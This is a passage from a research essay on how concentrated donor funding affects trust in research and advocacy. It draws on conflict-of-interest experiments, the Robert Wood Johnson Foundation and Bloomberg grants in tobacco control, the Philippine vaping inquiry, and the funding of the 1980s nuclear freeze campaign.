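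Kesselheim's physicians may have responded differently because each of them read several trials with different funders, which encouraged comparison, whereas the French and Dutch doctors read one summary with the disclosure among the other details. If this explanation is right, a line about funding at the end of a report may have little effect by itself, but an opponent who reads it aloud at a hearing may do considerable damage to the report's credibility.

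Barrios and colleagues drew attention to conflicts even more directly in a survey of two groups of economists and 1,500 American adults. Respondents rated how much they believed each of nine short descriptions of research findings. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28 percent.

The size of the drop depended on the conflict:

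- **Research grants and fees.** When the author of a study of a trading strategy had money from a firm that used the strategy, trust fell by 34 percent if the money was a grant and 40 percent if it was a consulting fee. The amount mattered less than one might expect. A fee of $10,000 cost 37 percent and a fee of $1 million cost 44 percent.
- **Control over publication.** When the company that supplied the data could review the paper before release, trust fell by 52 percent, the largest drop in the survey. When the company had given up that right, trust rose by 12 percent.
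- **Prior commitments.** Trust fell by 12 percent when a finding matched the argument of the author's earlier book, and by an average of 17 percent for political conflicts.

Respondents also lost less trust in a study when its findings went against the interest that might have biased it. Trust in a study that used a ride-sharing company's private data fell by 27 percent if the results suited the industry and by 13 percent if they did not. Trust fell by 32 percent when a Republican donor found that access to abortion had no effect on women's earnings, but did not change measurably when a Republican donor found that access raised earnings.

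People in a field were more forgiving of its conflicts of interest than outsiders were. If the trading study's author had received $1 million in consulting fees, financial economists' trust fell by 15 percent, compared with 36 percent among economists who study industrial competition. If a study of supermarket mergers was by a paid expert witness for a merging company, financial economists' trust fell by 39 percent and competition economists' by 23 percent. Researchers who think their own field's funding is harmless may therefore misjudge how it looks to a legislator.

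The percentages deserve some caution because respondents knew the survey was about conflicts of interest and reported the change in their own trust. They also answered in words, which Barrios and colleagues converted into numbers, counting a "serious" loss of trust as 50 percent and "somewhat" less trust as 20 percent. Evidence of changed behaviour is weaker. In two leading economics journals, papers with potential conflicts attracted about as many citations as papers without them. A medical study that Barrios and colleagues cite found that disclosing an author's conflict made a digest for family doctors 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to include the paper.

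Suspicion also affects researchers who have no conflict. Readers who expect some papers to be conflicted trust all papers a little less before they see any disclosure. Barrios and colleagues adjust for this with a formula:

Discount = r ÷ [1 − λ(1 − r)]

Here r is the drop in trust after disclosure and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted. With r at 28 percent and λ at 39 percent, the share found in the *American Economic Review*, the discount is 0.28 ÷ 0.72, so readers trust a conflicted paper 39 percent less than one they know to be clean. The 28 percent figure understates this gap because readers had already discounted both papers for possible conflicts. Only 2 percent of the economists thought that their colleagues disclosed conflicts appropriately, so readers probably trust clean papers less because of conflicts that other papers don't disclose.

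### Company money and philanthropic money

Most of these experiments tested money from companies. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) provides the closest evidence on nonprofits. Americans recruited online judged a proposed research partnership whose members were drawn from the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that campaigns on scientific issues. Each participant saw one of the 15 possible combinations. One experiment had 526 participants and was about the harms of trans fats, and another had 627 and was about the benefits of genetically modified grain.

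Including Kellogg's lowered the partnership's perceived fairness by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the nonprofit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27 points. Including the university or the government agency had no consistent effect. Participants who rated the partnership as fairer were also more willing to act on the research and to say that government should pay attention to it.

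Adding respectable partners did not fully make up for the company's involvement. In the trans fat experiment, the university, the agency and the nonprofit scored 5.29 for fairness without Kellogg's and 4.56 with it. In the grain experiment, the scores were much closer, at 5.03 and 4.80. When Besley and colleagues asked another 222 people to explain their views of the trans fat partnership, 69 percent of those who had seen Kellogg's on the list called its involvement a problem. One wrote that a food company's presence "makes me think of the tobacco industry and all that corruption". But 30 percent thought the other partners might keep the company in check.

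The Union of Concerned Scientists' good score is encouraging for philanthropic funding, but the evidence is indirect because the group was a research partner in these examples, not a donor. Besley and colleagues had also chosen it because students in an earlier test liked it better than similar groups. A less popular campaign group, or a billionaire with strong opinions, might have scored worse.

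In the other experiments, government money had mixed effects on trust. The physicians in Kesselheim's experiment trusted NIH-funded trials the most. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust in a merger study fell by 21 percent when its author had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for the US Department of Justice, and by 36 percent when a private company had paid the same fee. Respondents seem to have considered the payer's stake in the result and judged the government's to be smaller.

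None of these experiments tested a grant from a foundation that has firm views about a danger but no financial interest in it. The reactions to political commitments and earlier books suggest that such a grant would reduce trust in a study somewhat, though probably less than a company's money would. Whether the grant should count as a conflict of interest is also open to dispute. When Barrios and colleagues counted conflicts in published papers, they left out general research funders such as the National Science Foundation but included a health foundation's grants for research on healthcare. By the same rule, a pandemic-prevention foundation's grant for research on pandemics would count as a conflict.

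### Shared donors

Readers in these experiments judged one study or one partnership at a time. Nobody showed them several studies and varied whether the same donor had paid for all of them, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether people notice concentrated funding. Some of Besley's participants did reason about it in general terms. Of those whose partnership did not include Kellogg's, 12 percent said that differences between the partners would balance out their biases.

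The worked example suggests that this gap matters. With a 20 percent chance of a filter, a single positive study should raise the official's belief from 10 to 17.5 percent, compared with 23 percent if she trusted the donor completely. That discount of about a quarter is close to what people report in surveys. If she applied the same discount to each of the five studies separately, she would finish at 74 percent, but if she treated them as the output of one possibly filtered source, she would finish at 20 percent. A reader can therefore respond sensibly to each disclosure and still be badly overconfident about the studies as a whole because she didn't notice that they had the same donor.

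### Do policymakers react in the same way?

In the experiment closest to real policymaking, the political scientist Carey Doberstein tested how Canadian government policy analysts judge research. Two groups read identical excerpts, but one group saw false authors or institutions on some of them. Public Health Post describes the differences in credibility ratings as systematic and sometimes extraordinarily large. A minimum wage study by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, received the lowest average credibility rating from analysts who saw its true source. In a version with 701 analysts from four provincial governments, analysts rated a text as more credible when it was attributed to academics and less credible when it was attributed to a think tank or advocacy group, regardless of the content.

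These analysts seem harder on advocacy groups than the members of the public Besley studied, which is a reason not to assume that officials share the public's reactions. But the experiment changed the name on the research, not the name of its funder. Analysts also associate a think tank's name with its politics and its reputation for quality, and either could explain the penalty.

Surveys of the public point to funding more directly. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, cites a 2022 poll in which 48 percent of Americans considered think tank and policy experts valuable to society, compared with 79 percent for scientists and engineers. The most common reason for doubt was a possible hidden agenda, followed by a lack of transparency about funding. Some prominent institutes have resisted such transparency. In 2022 Quincy's online magazine,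 Responsible Statecraft, reported that the Heritage Foundation did not publicly name its donors and opposed donor disclosure as a threat to free speech and privacy. However, the poll recorded only stated concerns, and the Dutch psychiatrists held similar opinions without acting on them.

There is even less evidence on legislators and their staff, apart from the surveys of attitudes described earlier. None of the experiments reviewed here randomly varied who had paid for a study and then measured whether a legislator believed it, cited it or voted differently. None tested how any group of policymakers responds to funding from a concentrated philanthropic donor. Historical cases can partly fill this gap, because they record what governments did with a field's warnings and sometimes what officials said about its funders.

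## Did a few large donors help or hurt tobacco control?

Tobacco control probably gained more than it lost from its large donors, at least in the United States. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health philanthropy, entered the field in 1991. By then governments and medical bodies had spent four decades establishing that smoking kills, so legislators did not have to rely on the foundation for that conclusion. Donor money met more resistance abroad, where Bloomberg Philanthropies helped pay for a national regulator's work while experts still disagreed about the risks of vaping.

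### The evidence came first

Public bodies and medical charities paid for much of the early research on smoking and lung cancer. Britain's Medical Research Council supported Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, and the American Cancer Society ran a large study. The US Surgeon General's office later let both the tobacco industry and health groups veto candidates for the panel of ten scientists who wrote his 1964 report, so the companies could hardly say that campaigners had picked the panel.

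According to Bridgespan, the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968. Research on secondhand smoke in the 1970s then helped nonsmokers' rights groups grow, largely on money from concerned citizens. More than 500 municipalities had passed ordinances to protect nonsmokers by 1992.

The case for cigarette taxes also predates the foundation. Chaloupka, Levy and Huang (2011) write in *The Impact of Tax and Smoke-Free Air Policy Changes* that economic studies from 1981 and 1982 probably prompted some of that decade's state tax increases. California voters raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack in 1988 and set aside part of the revenue for tobacco control.

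Even the advocacy received public money. The National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, launched ASSIST, a programme that supported local tobacco control in 17 states. By the mid-1990s every state had some money from ASSIST or a similar federal programme, according to the National Academies, and the foundation's grants added to this in some states.

### What the foundation paid for

Steven Schroeder, the foundation's new president, was surprised to find it doing little about smoking. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that some board members feared controversy and others worried about the foundation's inexperience (Marchetti 1996, *Charities Try to Snuff Out Smoking*). He won them over with figures such as the 400,000 American deaths from smoking each year.

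The foundation went on to spend nearly $700 million between 1991 and 2009, according to *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft review for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation started with a $5 million policy research programme, which paid for 22 projects on subjects such as taxes, advertising and sales to minors. A larger programme followed. About a quarter of the early grantees who were interviewed said they were fairly new to tobacco policy.

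The largest programme, SmokeLess States, cost about $99 million and supported coalitions in nearly every state. From 2000, the coalitions had to work only on policy, mainly higher taxes, smoke-free laws and insurance coverage for treatment. The foundation could not pay for lobbying, so the coalitions had to raise matching money for it.

The foundation also gave $84 million to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which it helped create in 1996 as a national centre for research, publicity and strategy. In the early 2000s it supplied about $10 million of the Campaign's $15 million annual budget, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005). That two-thirds share alone puts the Campaign's Herfindahl index at 0.44 or more.

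### How a tax study reached a legislator

Frank Chaloupka, an economist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, received one of the first research grants in 1993. He and others studied how smokers respond to prices. By most estimates, a 10 percent rise in cigarette prices cuts consumption by 2.5 to 5 percent, and by more among young people.

Chaloupka (2009) says in *RWJF and Tobacco Policy Research* that the first rule for explaining this to politicians was "Don't talk like an economist!" Researchers wrote short briefs, met with the SmokeLess States coalitions and testified to legislators. They also helped the Campaign turn national findings into local forecasts. The Campaign's president, Matthew Myers, told the Chronicle that if a state was debating a tax, his staff could estimate within an hour how many fewer children would start smoking, how much revenue the tax would raise and how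 it would affect Medicaid costs.

A 2005 study found that young people smoked less where states spent more on tobacco control. The Campaign asked two of the researchers to apply their model to each state, then issued 50 separate press releases. In the one for Maine, it forecast that full funding would keep 19,870 children from smoking and save 6,350 of them from an early death. A New York legislative committee asked Myers to present the findings in person. He said that without the Campaign's work, "four scientists would've seen" the study.

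The foundation had paid for the study and for most of the Campaign's budget. Some of the spending whose effects the study measured also came from the foundation, through SmokeLess States grants. A legislator who read the study, saw the press release and met the local coalition might have thought that three independent sources agreed, when all three depended on the foundation.

The tax finding could hold up even if readers gave much less weight to research funded by the foundation. Chaloupka and colleagues count well over 100 studies from the United States and other high-income countries showing that higher prices reduce tobacco use, and some of that research is older than the foundation's first tobacco grant. The study of state spending had much less independent support.

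Legislators also had reason to raise cigarette taxes whether or not they trusted anyone's research, because they needed the money. Congress passed its small increases of the 1980s and early 1990s mainly to reduce the deficit. Health seems to have mattered more in 2009, when the federal tax rose from 39 cents to just over $1 a pack, though that revenue paid for children's health insurance.

There is more direct evidence that the US Food and Drug Administration used foundation-funded work. John Slade, a physician with a foundation grant, searched court papers, patents and industry documents for evidence that tobacco met the legal definition of a drug. The agency cited his comments when it claimed authority over nicotine in 1996, and its commentary cited six studies from the foundation's research programme. Open Philanthropy points out that six citations mean little unless we know how many other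 studies the agency cited. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's claim in 2000, and Congress granted the authority in 2009 after a long campaign in which Tobacco-Free Kids was prominent.

### How much credit the foundation deserves

In 2009 the foundation hired the Center for Public Program Evaluation to assess two decades of its tobacco work. The centre's president, George Grob, was a former deputy inspector general of the federal health department. His team reviewed grant records and published literature and interviewed more than 50 of the foundation's staff, grantees and collaborators, who had good reason to view the programme favourably.

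The 2011 assessment covers what the funders and advocates did together. It does not give the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation a share of the credit because, according to the foundation's summary, it was "not possible to categorically attribute or allocate a fair share" to any one funder.

In the companion estimates, Chaloupka and colleagues looked at the effects of policies, whoever was responsible for them. They compared what happened with a simulation in which state and federal cigarette taxes and state smoke-free laws stayed as they were in January 1993. They also included the price increase that followed the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, in which tobacco companies settled lawsuits brought by the states.

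| Policy change | Fewer smokers in 2010 | Deaths averted by 2010 | Fewer smokers in 2063 | Deaths averted by 2063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and federal taxes | 2.4 million | 17,000 | 6.3 million | 894,000 |
| State smoke-free laws | 1.7 million | 19,000 | 2.4 million | 674,000 |
| Both, plus the settlement's price increase | 5.3 million | 60,000 | 12.0 million | 2.1 million |

Most of the deaths come after 2010 because smoking takes decades to kill. The model assumes a 10 percent price increase lowers the share of people who smoke by 6 percent among under-18s and by 1 percent among those aged 35 and over. It also assumes that banning smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars lowers the share by 10 percent. The projections to 2063 assume that taxes keep pace with inflation.

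The estimates are conservative in some ways, since they leave out local taxes and bans, advertising campaigns and deaths from secondhand smoke. But the comparison with a country that froze its policies in 1993 favors the campaigners, because states had been raising cigarette taxes for decades without them. The foundation had also paid for all three stages of the work: the research, the advocacy based on it and an estimate of the results. Chaloupka disclosed that he was a long-standing grantee, and he had evaluated SmokeLess States for the foundation.

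That evaluation linked SmokeLess States funding to higher taxes and stronger smoke-free laws. Thirty-five of the states with coalitions raised their cigarette taxes, by an average of 51 cents a pack. But coalitions may have been easier to build where politicians were already willing to act. Open Philanthropy's reviewer complained that the evaluations rarely showed how a coalition had changed a vote, and general histories of the fight over tobacco said little about philanthropy. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco* acknowledges that nobody knows how smoking rates would have changed without the foundation. Most plausibly, the foundation sped up policies that already had evidence and allies behind them.

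The foundation commissioned almost 70 interviews about its main grantee, Tobacco-Free Kids, with people who included federal policymakers, journalists and critics of the group. But the account by the Harvard Family Research Project (2007) describes how the interviewers worked, not what the policymakers said about the group.

### Complaints from allies

Some of the sharpest early criticism came from other anti-smoking groups. In 1996, John Banzhaf of Action on Smoking and Health told Marchetti that foundations were paying for education and policy research and avoiding anything on "the cutting edge". His group had helped get cigarette advertising off television, and he thought lawsuits achieved more per dollar. Doctors Ought to Care, which ridiculed cigarette brands and protested at events they sponsored, had applied to the foundation twice without success.

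Robin Hobart of Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights described a researcher who wanted to study the economic effects of restaurant smoking rules. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had turned her down, and she did not know where else to apply. Hobart asked what such people could do if "Robert Wood Johnson is the only game in town". A foundation vice-president replied that the foundation often received several hundred applications for about 20 grants and would welcome more funders.

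Rejected applicants may be biased, but their complaints fit the pattern of channelling. The foundation favoured coalitions, research and professional communications over confrontation. Its largest grantee, Tobacco-Free Kids, could also make compromises that affected everyone else. It angered many allies by joining settlement talks with the industry in the 1990s. It later negotiated privately with Philip Morris over the bill to regulate tobacco, according to a Roll Call report quoted in SourceWatch's *The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids*.

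Dependence on the foundation caused trouble when it changed priorities. A new president decided in 2003 to wind down the tobacco programmes and concentrate on childhood obesity. The laws stayed in force, but many of the local coalitions faded once the grants ended.

### The Johnson & Johnson shares

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's money came from Johnson & Johnson, which also sold products to help people quit smoking. The foundation owned about 21 percent of the company in the early 1970s, according to its *Our History*. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (Stuckler, Basu and McKee, 2011) reported that the stake was still worth more than $800 million around 2010 and that some people had sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company.

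*Boycott Johnson & Johnson* (2005), a blog that opposed smoking bans and claimed to speak for bars, restaurants and their suppliers, alleged that the foundation promoted bans so that Johnson & Johnson could sell more nicotine patches. The Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, advised scepticism of anything involving the foundation because it believed the foundation's real goal was health care paid for with other people's money.

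Under the definition used here, the foundation was an interested donor, because higher taxes and smoking bans make more people try to quit, and some of them buy patches. That doesn't show that the shares motivated the programme. The board was initially reluctant to take on tobacco, which would be unlikely if its aim was to sell patches, and treatment accounted for only about 18 percent of the spending. Stuckler and colleagues thought the ties deserved scrutiny but acknowledged that they could not tell whether such ties had affected any decision.

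In *How RWJF Is Reckoning with Its History* (2026), the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation admitted that its public accounts had minimised its relationship with the company. A former president recalled board members suggesting that the foundation had "a responsibility to maintain the integrity of the company". The admission does not mention tobacco, but it weakens any defence that relies on the foundation's assurances of its independence.

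None of this seems to have hurt the campaign much with policymakers. In 2009, four years after the boycott call, Congress passed its largest cigarette tax increase and the law on tobacco regulation, and states kept banning smoking in bars. Legislators who doubted the foundation's motives could still rely on the Surgeon General.

Public funding did not stop the attacks either. The tobacco companies worked to counter ASSIST even before it started, according to *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, a chapter in a National Cancer Institute monograph. They accused the programme of lobbying illegally with taxpayers' money. A determined opponent can object to almost any funder, so an objection is weak evidence that the funding was a mistake.

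### Bloomberg's grants abroad

Michael Bloomberg, who made his fortune in financial data, became a major funder of tobacco control in the mid-2000s. As mayor of New York, he had raised the city's cigarette tax from 8 cents to $1.50 a pack and banned smoking in bars. His foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, has since committed more than $1.5 billion to tobacco control, mainly in low- and middle-income countries. It works through partners that include the World Health Organization (WHO) and Tobacco-Free Kids. This gave Tobacco-Free Kids a second large donor.

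Bloomberg has no known financial stake in tobacco or in products for quitting, but he has firm views that put him on one side of a scientific dispute over vaping. British health authorities have encouraged smokers to switch to e-cigarettes, which they consider far less harmful than cigarettes. The WHO has stressed the risks to young people and favours strict regulation. In 2019 Bloomberg pledged $160 million to a US campaign against flavoured e-cigarettes. A government that accepted all the evidence on cigarettes could reasonably ask whether his grantees were giving it a balanced account of vaping.

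### The Philippine inquiry

In January 2020 a Philippine law banned the sale of e-cigarettes and heated tobacco to anyone under 21 and put the country's Food and Drug Administration in charge of regulating them. The agency had accepted a $150,430 grant from the Bloomberg tobacco programme through the International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease, which manages some of the programme's grants.

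In December 2020, while the agency was preparing rules on vaping, Representatives Deogracias Victor Savellano and Estrellita Suansing filed a resolution calling for an inquiry. The resolution alleged that the agency and other public bodies had taken private money in exchange for predetermined policies against a legal industry. At a hearing in March 2021, agency officials confirmed that the agency had received the grant but denied that the donor had dictated its rules.

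The critics presented this as a question of sovereignty, because Filipino voters can remove a legislator but have no control over an American billionaire who helps pay for their regulator. Even without a bribe or an explicit bargain, an understaffed agency may do more of whatever a donor will pay for, and the companies it regulates may then doubt that they will get a fair hearing.

Supporters of the agency could answer that foreign donors routinely help health ministries in poorer countries and that this grant was small. The WHO's tobacco treaty, which the Philippines ratified in 2005, also requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry but has no equivalent rule for health charities. This is a good legal argument, but it does not settle whether a regulator should take money from a campaigner while writing rules on the campaigner's issue.

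The critics also had interests at stake. Savellano represented part of Ilocos Sur, a leading tobacco-growing province. Under a 1992 law, provinces that grow Virginia tobacco receive a share of the excise tax on cigarettes made from it, so the industry supports local government budgets as well as farmers. These ties help explain why the legislators objected to this particular grant, but they do not refute the sovereignty argument, any more than Bloomberg's money refutes the evidence on vaping.

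The House passed a new vaping bill in May 2021, about two months after the hearing, and the Senate passed its version that December. The final measure became law in July 2022 without the president's signature, although the health department had urged a veto. The law moved the main authority over vaping products from the health regulator to the Department of Trade and Industry and lowered the minimum age for buying them from 21 to 18.

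### Did the grant cost the agency its authority?

Congress gave the agency its powers in January 2020, learned more about its funding over the following year and then took most of those powers away. This timing doesn't prove that the grant caused the reversal, but the disclosure probably made the agency harder to defend, since its supporters had to explain the money before they could discuss health.

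But the preference for the trade department was much older. A 2003 law had put that department in charge of the committee overseeing tobacco and given the industry a seat on it. Tobacco companies had also spent years in court disputing the Food and Drug Administration's authority over their products. In July 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could regulate the health aspects of tobacco, just as Congress was moving oversight of vaping to the trade department.

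The law's contents also suggest that the grant was a pretext. Concern about foreign money would be an obvious reason to ban such grants or require agencies to publish them, but not to let 18-year-olds buy vapes. A legislator who had supported the agency in 2020 and changed sides because of the grant would be better evidence that it mattered. Without such evidence, the grant looks more like a useful argument for people who already wanted weaker rules than the reason the agency lost its authority.

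In a partly comparable case, India's home ministry investigated Bloomberg's funding of local anti-tobacco groups in the 2010s, also out of concern about foreign influence. India banned the sale of e-cigarettes in 2019. The same objection to the same donor preceded a stricter policy in India and a looser one in the other country, which suggests that domestic politics mattered more than the source of the money.

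Even so, Bloomberg's programme took an avoidable risk by funding a regulator, which, unlike a campaign group, has to judge impartially between the sides. The grant was small enough that the Philippine government or a neutral international body could have covered it, which would have given the agency's opponents fewer grounds for criticism.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new body called the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation would fund research on ending smoking, including research on cigarette alternatives, which the company also sold. The foundation's first president was Derek Yach, a former WHO official who had helped develop the tobacco treaty.

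The foundation openly named its funder and said it was independent, but its governing documents contained loopholes on conflicts of interest. By July 2018 it had not published its contracts, its early correspondence with the company or a conflict-of-interest policy that nobody could waive. No later safeguard could change the fact that the company had paid for the private negotiations that settled the foundation's purpose and its choice of president.

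Within weeks of the announcement, the WHO said it would not work with the foundation and that governments should not either. In early 2018, the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada pledged not to take its money. Their distrust had a long history. American tobacco companies had set up a research committee in 1954 that promised impartial science, and in 2006 a US federal judge found that the companies had spent decades deceiving the public about smoking.

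Some journals, including *PLOS Medicine* and *The BMJ*, already refused to publish research funded by tobacco companies. In 2021 the *European Respiratory Journal* retracted a study of Covid-19 patients in Mexico because two of its authors had not disclosed links to the industry. One of those links was a role in a Greek organisation that the foundation had funded. The journal alleged no other misconduct. Retraction is a much harsher penalty than the drop in confidence that most experiments on industry funding have found.

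Such a policy will sometimes exclude sound research, and it leaves studies of vaping to funders with strong views of their own. But the health bodies had better grounds for it than the legislators had for objecting to Bloomberg. Philip Morris International profited from both cigarettes and their proposed replacements, and its industry had already used research funding to mislead the public. In 2023 the company paid a final $120 million or more, and the foundation ended their agreement. The next year the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would take no more money from the industry, although it still had that payment to spend.

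## Who paid for the nuclear freeze and arms control, and who believed them?

Large donors paid for less of the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign than its critics implied, and the best-known attack on its backing concerned Moscow rather than foundations. The specialists who studied arms control relied much more on foundations, but they do not seem to have lost Congress's trust as a result. In 1991, senators of both parties acted on a Harvard study after the president of the foundation that funded it arranged and attended a briefing.

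### Who paid for the freeze?

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, who ran a disarmament research institute in Massachusetts, joined three peace groups that had religious roots in publishing a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race." They asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that more than 2.3 million Americans signed petitions for the freeze, and that in 1982 it won referendums in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Every major US religious body outside the fundamentalist denominations supported it.

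The Philanthropy Roundtable, which is hostile to the movement, says "a handful of major donors" were central to it. Its main evidence is that the Ford Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Rockefeller Family Fund spent about $7 million building up anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982. That averages less than $800,000 a year, and six of those nine years had passed before Forsberg published her proposal. The figure also covers anti-nuclear groups in general, so it is weak evidence of how much the freeze campaign itself received.

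Joan Kroc, heiress to the McDonald's fortune, spent millions on disarmament advocacy in 1985, including advertisements in major publications. Her money came too late to explain the freeze campaign's rise. By then the House of Representatives had passed a freeze resolution, the Democrats had put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and the press had largely lost interest. The Ploughshares Fund, which the activist Sally Lilienthal founded in 1981, was better timed to help. It was set up to coordinate donations to disarmament groups and guide their strategies, so channelling was part of its design. It has since given out more than $100 million, but over decades.

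There is also evidence of many small gifts. On one day in October 1983, supporters held about 200 sponsored walks. *Americans walk for N-freeze* (1983), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, gives the organisers' unofficial total as $610,000 from 118,764 sponsors, or about $5 each. Some of this was still only pledged, but the total was nearly as much as the three foundations had spent in an average year.

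Small donors did not always get much for their money. The journalist Steven Waldman reported in the Washington Monthly that political committees run by Representative Edward Markey, who wrote the House freeze resolution, raised about $1.7 million from 50,000 people. He wrote that one of the committees gave candidates only 3 percent of its receipts in the 1983–84 election cycle, while similar committees gave an average of 15 percent.

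The best figures on peace groups' income come from after the campaign's peak. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) reports surveys of the same groups in 1988 and 1992. Among the larger groups in 1992, most of which had budgets above $30,000, 13 percent got at least half their income from foundations and 28 percent got at least half from individual gifts and bequests. Among the smaller groups, 84 percent had no foundation money. Churches mattered more as a source of people than of money. Of the 174 groups that said in 1988 they served a particular constituency, 100 named a religious one, but only 5 percent of the larger groups in 1992 got half their income from church grants.

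These figures are incomplete, because a third of the larger groups did not answer the question about income and the survey missed groups that had already closed. "Individual gifts" also combines $5 sponsors with major donors such as Joan Kroc. A modest grant could dominate a group's budget, since in 1988 the median larger group spent about $85,000 a year and the median smaller one $6,250. The financial reports in the State Historical Society of Missouri's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign Records, 1980-1988* would probably give a more exact answer for the freeze itself. On the available evidence, the campaign had many funders, and foundations were a useful minority of them.

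Foundations may still have influenced parts of the movement. In *Corporate Interests, Philanthropies, and the Peace Movement*, published in the mid-1980s, Talmadge Wright, Felix Rodriguez and Howard Waitzkin argued that grants had shaped the medical peace groups. That would fit foundations' usual preference for experts over protesters. But tax law also encouraged educational work. Colwell and Bond found that far more peace groups did educational work than electoral work, and they attributed this to the limits on what tax-exempt organisations may do. A doctors' group might have lectured on burns and radiation to please a foundation, to protect its tax status, or simply because doctors knew about those subjects.

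### Reagan's charge of foreign agents

President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze because he thought it would lock in a Soviet lead in nuclear weapons. In October 1982 he told veterans' groups that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the honest people in the movement. When a reporter asked at a press conference on 11 November whether he had evidence of foreign involvement, Reagan said there was "plenty". He called the overwhelming majority of supporters sincere, but said there was no question that foreign agents had been "sent to help instigate and help create" the movement.

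One of his main sources was John Barron's *Reader's Digest* article *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* (1982). Barron argued that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had induced millions of patriotic people to make common cause with the Soviet Union. He compared its methods to cigarette advertising, which used simple slogans to distract people from the real question. He also wrote that nearly all the funds of the World Peace Council, an international body that supported Soviet policy, came secretly from Moscow, and that the Soviets had long smuggled $1 million to $2 million a year to the Communist Party USA.

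Forsberg replied in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* that Barron's article made only three specific allegations against the freeze campaign, none involving a payment. The first was that the campaign held its founding conference in March 1981, a month after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, mentioned a freeze in a speech. Forsberg pointed out that she had published her proposal a year earlier. The second was that two Soviet guests had attended the conference. They gave a public talk, showed little enthusiasm for a freeze, and wanted the United States to ratify an existing arms treaty instead. The third was that a freeze supporter from a Quaker organisation had gone to the first meeting of the US Peace Council, the American branch of the World Peace Council. Forsberg said he had stayed for two hours to make sure that his organisation was not involved.

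Forsberg was defending her own campaign, but the public record supports her on the dates. Voters in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approved a freeze in November 1980, before Brezhnev's speech.

Reagan also cited the House Intelligence Committee, which had held closed hearings on Soviet influence in July 1982 and released most of the testimony late that year. The main witness was Edward O'Malley, the FBI's assistant director for intelligence. A White House memo in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982) collects the passages most helpful to the president. O'Malley testified that the KGB had secretly passed money to the Communist Party USA, whose members held key positions in the US Peace Council. Both organisations had helped plan a disarmament rally in New York on 12 June 1982. KGB officers had asked their contacts in the peace movement to report on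 meetings and hand out leaflets. But O'Malley credited none of these groups with the rally's turnout, which he put at about 500,000.

The committee's chairman, the Democrat Edward Boland, said the hearings had produced "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate the nuclear freeze movement". An FBI report released in March 1983 supported him.

The *Wall Street Journal* attacked Boland in an editorial of 20 December 1982, a copy of which is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983). The paper said that nobody had credited Communists with the rally's turnout, and that the real worry was their influence on its message. It had seen no banners there against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. It accepted that most supporters were sincere and that the movement would exist without the Communists, but thought the movement should expel them, as American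 labour unions had once done.

The testimony supports only part of what Reagan said. Soviet-backed groups helped plan the New York rally, and the KGB tried to influence the peace movement, but the evidence does not show that foreign agents helped create the freeze campaign or that Soviet money reached it. Reagan's staff seem to have preferred a weaker claim. In January 1983 Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council advised that the president say no more on the subject. He wrote that the House report supported Reagan's "careful and limited statement that there is influence", which is much less than Reagan had told the press.

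The objection that Moscow was funding the campaign failed because nobody could connect Soviet money to it. If Moscow had been paying, the objection would have been very strong, since the Soviet government had an obvious stake in American weapons policy and was hiding its payments to the Communist Party.

Other opponents focused on funding from within the United States. *Freeze Campaign Is Flim Flam Not Grassroots*, an article on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, complained that the groups lobbying for a freeze met every Monday at the same house in Washington and that four of them had received federal money. These facts show that professional lobbyists worked for the freeze, but they do not explain why millions of people voted for it.

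### Did the accusation work?

According to Wittner, five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favour of a freeze and 20 percent against, almost the same as in six polls the year before. The House passed its freeze resolution in the spring of 1983, after months of publicity about the KGB. The Republican-majority Senate defeated a similar resolution.

These results are only indirect evidence about the campaigners' credibility, because the polls measured support for the freeze itself. A voter could distrust the organisers and still want both countries to stop building warheads. The accusation may also have hardened opposition among people who already disliked the idea. But if Reagan meant to frighten moderate supporters away, there is little sign that he succeeded.

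White House records suggest that Reagan's officials took the freeze movement's popularity seriously from the start. Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes memos from spring 1982. William Clark, the national security adviser, thought the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another official, Red Cavaney, advised against deriding supporters, because their beliefs might have moral roots. James Cicconi, an assistant to the White House chief of staff, wanted to adopt the word "freeze" to win over part of the movement. None of this advice treated the campaign as a Soviet creation.

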